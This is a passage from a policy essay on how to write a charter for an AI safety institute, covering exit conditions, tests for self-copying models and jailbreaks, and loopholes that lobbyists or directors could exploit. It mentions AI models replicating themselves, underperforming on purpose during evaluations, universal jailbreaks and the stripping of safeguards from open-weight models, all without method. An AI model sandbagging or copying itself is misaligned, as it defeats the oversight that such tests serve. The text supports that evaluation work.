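6. Ministers may change a task only after the panel has published a verdict on the old version. Money from a finished task returns to the treasury.
7. Handover begins in January 2032, or as soon as a finite task ends. Each new owner must repeat one of the institute's tests and get the same result.
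8. The self-copying task reopens when models from two developers pass the test in nine runs out of ten. The safeguards task reopens when anyone reports a universal jailbreak in a released model. If a new owner neglects a standing function for 90 days, the function must move to another body. In each case the responsible minister has 30 days to act or explain to the legislature why not.

Neither the AI companies nor the institute's staff have a vote on the panel. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that under current safety frameworks, a developer chooses the risk categories, sets the thresholds and decides that its own safeguards are sufficient.

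Clause 6 responds to the shifts in the British institute's mandate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two in 15 months.

Giving the self-copying test to a standards body follows a route Britain may take. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute's work with developers could later inform formal technical standards, and that the institute does not want to impose requirements itself.

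### Four futures

A useful charter should lead to different decisions in different futures. In one future, the risk fades because defences outside the models improve. Laboratories screen every DNA order, cloud companies quickly shut down stray AI agents, and developers relax their models' safeguards because they matter little. In a second, models become far more capable but their safeguards still work. In a third, models' capabilities exceed what any test can measure. In a fourth, models and safeguards stay much as they were in 2026, and the institute publishes reports that nobody uses.

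The table gives the verdict on each task under the first draft and after repairs.

| Task and version | Risk fades | Safeguards hold | Tests outrun | Reports unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying test, draft | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Self-copying test, repaired | Met | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Safeguards, draft | Not met | Met | Unable to tell | Not met |
| Safeguards, repaired | No longer needed | Met | Unable to tell | Not met |
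| Pre-release testing, draft | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Pre-release testing, repaired | Shrink | Continue | Continue, with early review | Get powers or stop |
| Advice, draft | Working | Working | Working | Working |
| Advice, repaired | Working | Working | Working | Failing |

The first draft does badly because three of its four measures count only what the institute does, so their results would be the same whether or not its work made any difference.

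Under the repaired measure, the self-copying test must be published, must still separate stronger models from weaker ones a year later, and must be in use by at least two outside organisations. The one-year condition is there because a new test may not stay difficult for long. On 11 of the British institute's self-replication tasks, the best model's success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025.

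The safeguards measure gives different results in different futures, but it gives the wrong one if the risk fades. Developers who no longer needed strong safeguards would let them weaken, and the institute would keep failing them on something that no longer mattered. The fix is to let the panel close the task as "no longer needed" if models with their safeguards switched off do no serious harm against the defences then in ordinary use. The panel would need two years of trials showing that such models neither help untrained people complete harmless stand-ins for an attack nor keep copies of themselves running. It would also need evidence that the models weren't underperforming on purpose, so the condition would be hard to meet.

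On the same evidence, the institute would test only a random third of new models before release. It would return to testing every new model if any model reached a fifth of a danger level the panel had set in advance. If developers fixed fewer than half of the serious weaknesses the institute reported before release, the legislature would have six months to choose between giving the institute the power to delay a release and ending the tests.

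Advice is the hardest task to measure. Many of the ten achievements in Beaumont's review of 2025 are activities or outputs, such as models tested, partnerships launched and tools released, although Beaumont also says that the institute helped developers fix vulnerabilities. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that officials will use the Trends Report "to inform policy decisions" but doesn't name any. Byrne's transcript shows that the prime minister quoted the institute's November letter to MPs, but that isn't evidence that anyone acted on the advice.

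The corrected measure covers ten recommendations a year. Ministers must answer each one in writing within 60 days, and the advice counts as working if they answer at least eight. A rejection counts as an answer, because an institute can give useful advice that elected politicians have good reasons to refuse. If the advice falls short two years in a row, the £4 million goes to the chief scientist's office.

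With these repairs, if the risk fades, both finite tasks end, pre-release testing costs about £7 million, and the institute's budget falls from £40 million a year to about £15 million. If safeguards hold while capability grows, the institute keeps £28 million a year, because models that could do great harm without their safeguards still need testing.

If AI capabilities advance faster than the institute's tests, the institute keeps its full budget, and a new clause requires an early review whenever three tests become obsolete within a year. The "unable to tell" verdict matters most in this case. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the British institute's directors warned in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more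 powerful systems.

### An opponent and a self-interested director

Finke argues that a condition for relaxing limits on AI should track the real risk even when companies work hard to satisfy it and others work to block it. The same test suits a charter's condition for ending the institute's mandate. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed has a condition for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose, so drafters have few precedents to copy.

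Someone who wants the institute closed, such as an AI company's lobbyist, could reach 35 successes fastest by counting near-identical models from well-defended companies. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and two smaller models from the same family on 22 September. The amended charter counts only one test per developer per quarter, always of the most capable system the developer sells, and covers every developer with more than a million users in the country. With five such developers, 35 tests take seven quarters, which leaves one quarter to spare.

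A company could also pass by making its model refuse every question about biology. Even honest improvements can make a model refuse more harmless requests. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99% to 95.3%. Under the amended charter, a model holds only if it also answers at least 95% of a fixed set of harmless questions.

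A hostile minister could reply to every recommendation with "we will consider this", so the amendment requires the minister to accept each one, reject it, or set a date within six months for a decision.

A director who wants the safeguards task to last for ever could include *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download, in the sample. Users can easily remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off its filters, and the British institute's experts defeated one such model's safeguards in only 20 minutes. The task would then almost certainly never succeed.

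Leaving out open-weight models overstates success, because attackers can use them too. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Strong safeguards on closed models therefore mostly give defenders time to prepare. The amended charter limits the safeguards task to closed models but requires the panel to publish the current lag beside its verdict. Finke suggests starting an agreement before anyone knows how to write its exit conditions, and giving a new body several years to propose them. The charter similarly requires the panel to propose a criterion for open-weight models by 2030 or explain why it can't.

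Another director might want to leave after a success, and could restart the count of 35 after each failure until the safeguards happened to pass 35 tests in a row. Over 70 tests, safeguards that fail 10% of the time would then have an 11% chance of passing, more than twice the intended 5%. The two attempts must therefore have fixed starting dates, and a single failure must fail the whole attempt.

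After the task closed, a director who wanted its funding back could pay for an enormous search, which would inevitably find a jailbreak, and announce the result. Finke similarly warns that someone who wants to keep limits on AI could deliberately cause incidents. The amended trigger requires a separate team that hasn't seen the attack to find a universal jailbreak with the standard 70 expert hours and 10,000 chip-hours, so a false alarm leads to one test instead of a new programme.

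A director could abuse the advice measure too, by filling reports with trivial suggestions that ministers would readily accept. The panel, not the director, therefore chooses which ten recommendations to track each year.

These amendments make the charter longer and will not remove every loophole. Before adopting it, the legislature could pay two outside teams to spend a week looking for those that remain. One team would look for ways to get the institute closed while the danger remains, and the other for ways to keep it open after the danger has gone. Both could use only moves that the text allows.

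### What changes for an independent evaluator

An independent evaluator can use most of this charter, but it can't compel access before a release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* thanks OpenAI for the opportunity to test the model, and such access can end at any time. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave its private testers a clearer view of the safeguards than customers get, but it chose the testers and controlled their access. An evaluator should therefore publish a list of the models it asked to test and didn't get. Its contracts should let it report bad results without the company's approval, apart from details that would help an attacker.

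The safeguards task is easier to keep independent because it uses products already on sale. FAR.AI's ranking shows that a nonprofit can compare several companies' models under the same conditions. It also shows how much a verdict can depend on the search for jailbreaks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, while the British institute had found some in every round of testing before the launch, according to the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks by then, so the results don't strictly conflict. Still, an evaluator should publish how hard it searched alongside its verdict.

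In a charter for a donor-funded evaluator, the board and main donors take the legislature's role and should agree in advance to fund the final year and the handover. The evaluator has no ministers to advise, so the best measure of whether its work is used is the share of reported weaknesses that developers fix. Another evaluator will probably take over the work, so confidentiality agreements need a clause that allows the transfer.

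### A one-page checklist

1. Has someone labelled every task finite or standing?
2. Does each finite task have a quantity, a threshold, a list of systems covered, a time window, a required search effort, a judge and a result that counts as failure?
3. Does the required effort include both expert time and computing power?
4. Has a statistician calculated how many tests the stated confidence needs, including any second attempt?
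5. How likely is a genuinely good result to fail the test by bad luck?
6. Does each standing function have a measure of whether anyone uses the work, and a rule for shrinking it?
7. Is there enough time before the review to collect the evidence, and an event that would bring the review forward?
8. Can the judges answer "unable to tell", and do any of them gain from either verdict?
9. What happens on the day after the deadline if nobody has voted?
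10. What happens if a company refuses access?
11. Does each duty have a next owner that has agreed to take it and has the money?
12. Which event reopens each finished task, who watches for it, and who must act?
13. Does any measure give the same answer in all four futures?
14. Have an opponent and a self-interested director both tried to cheat?
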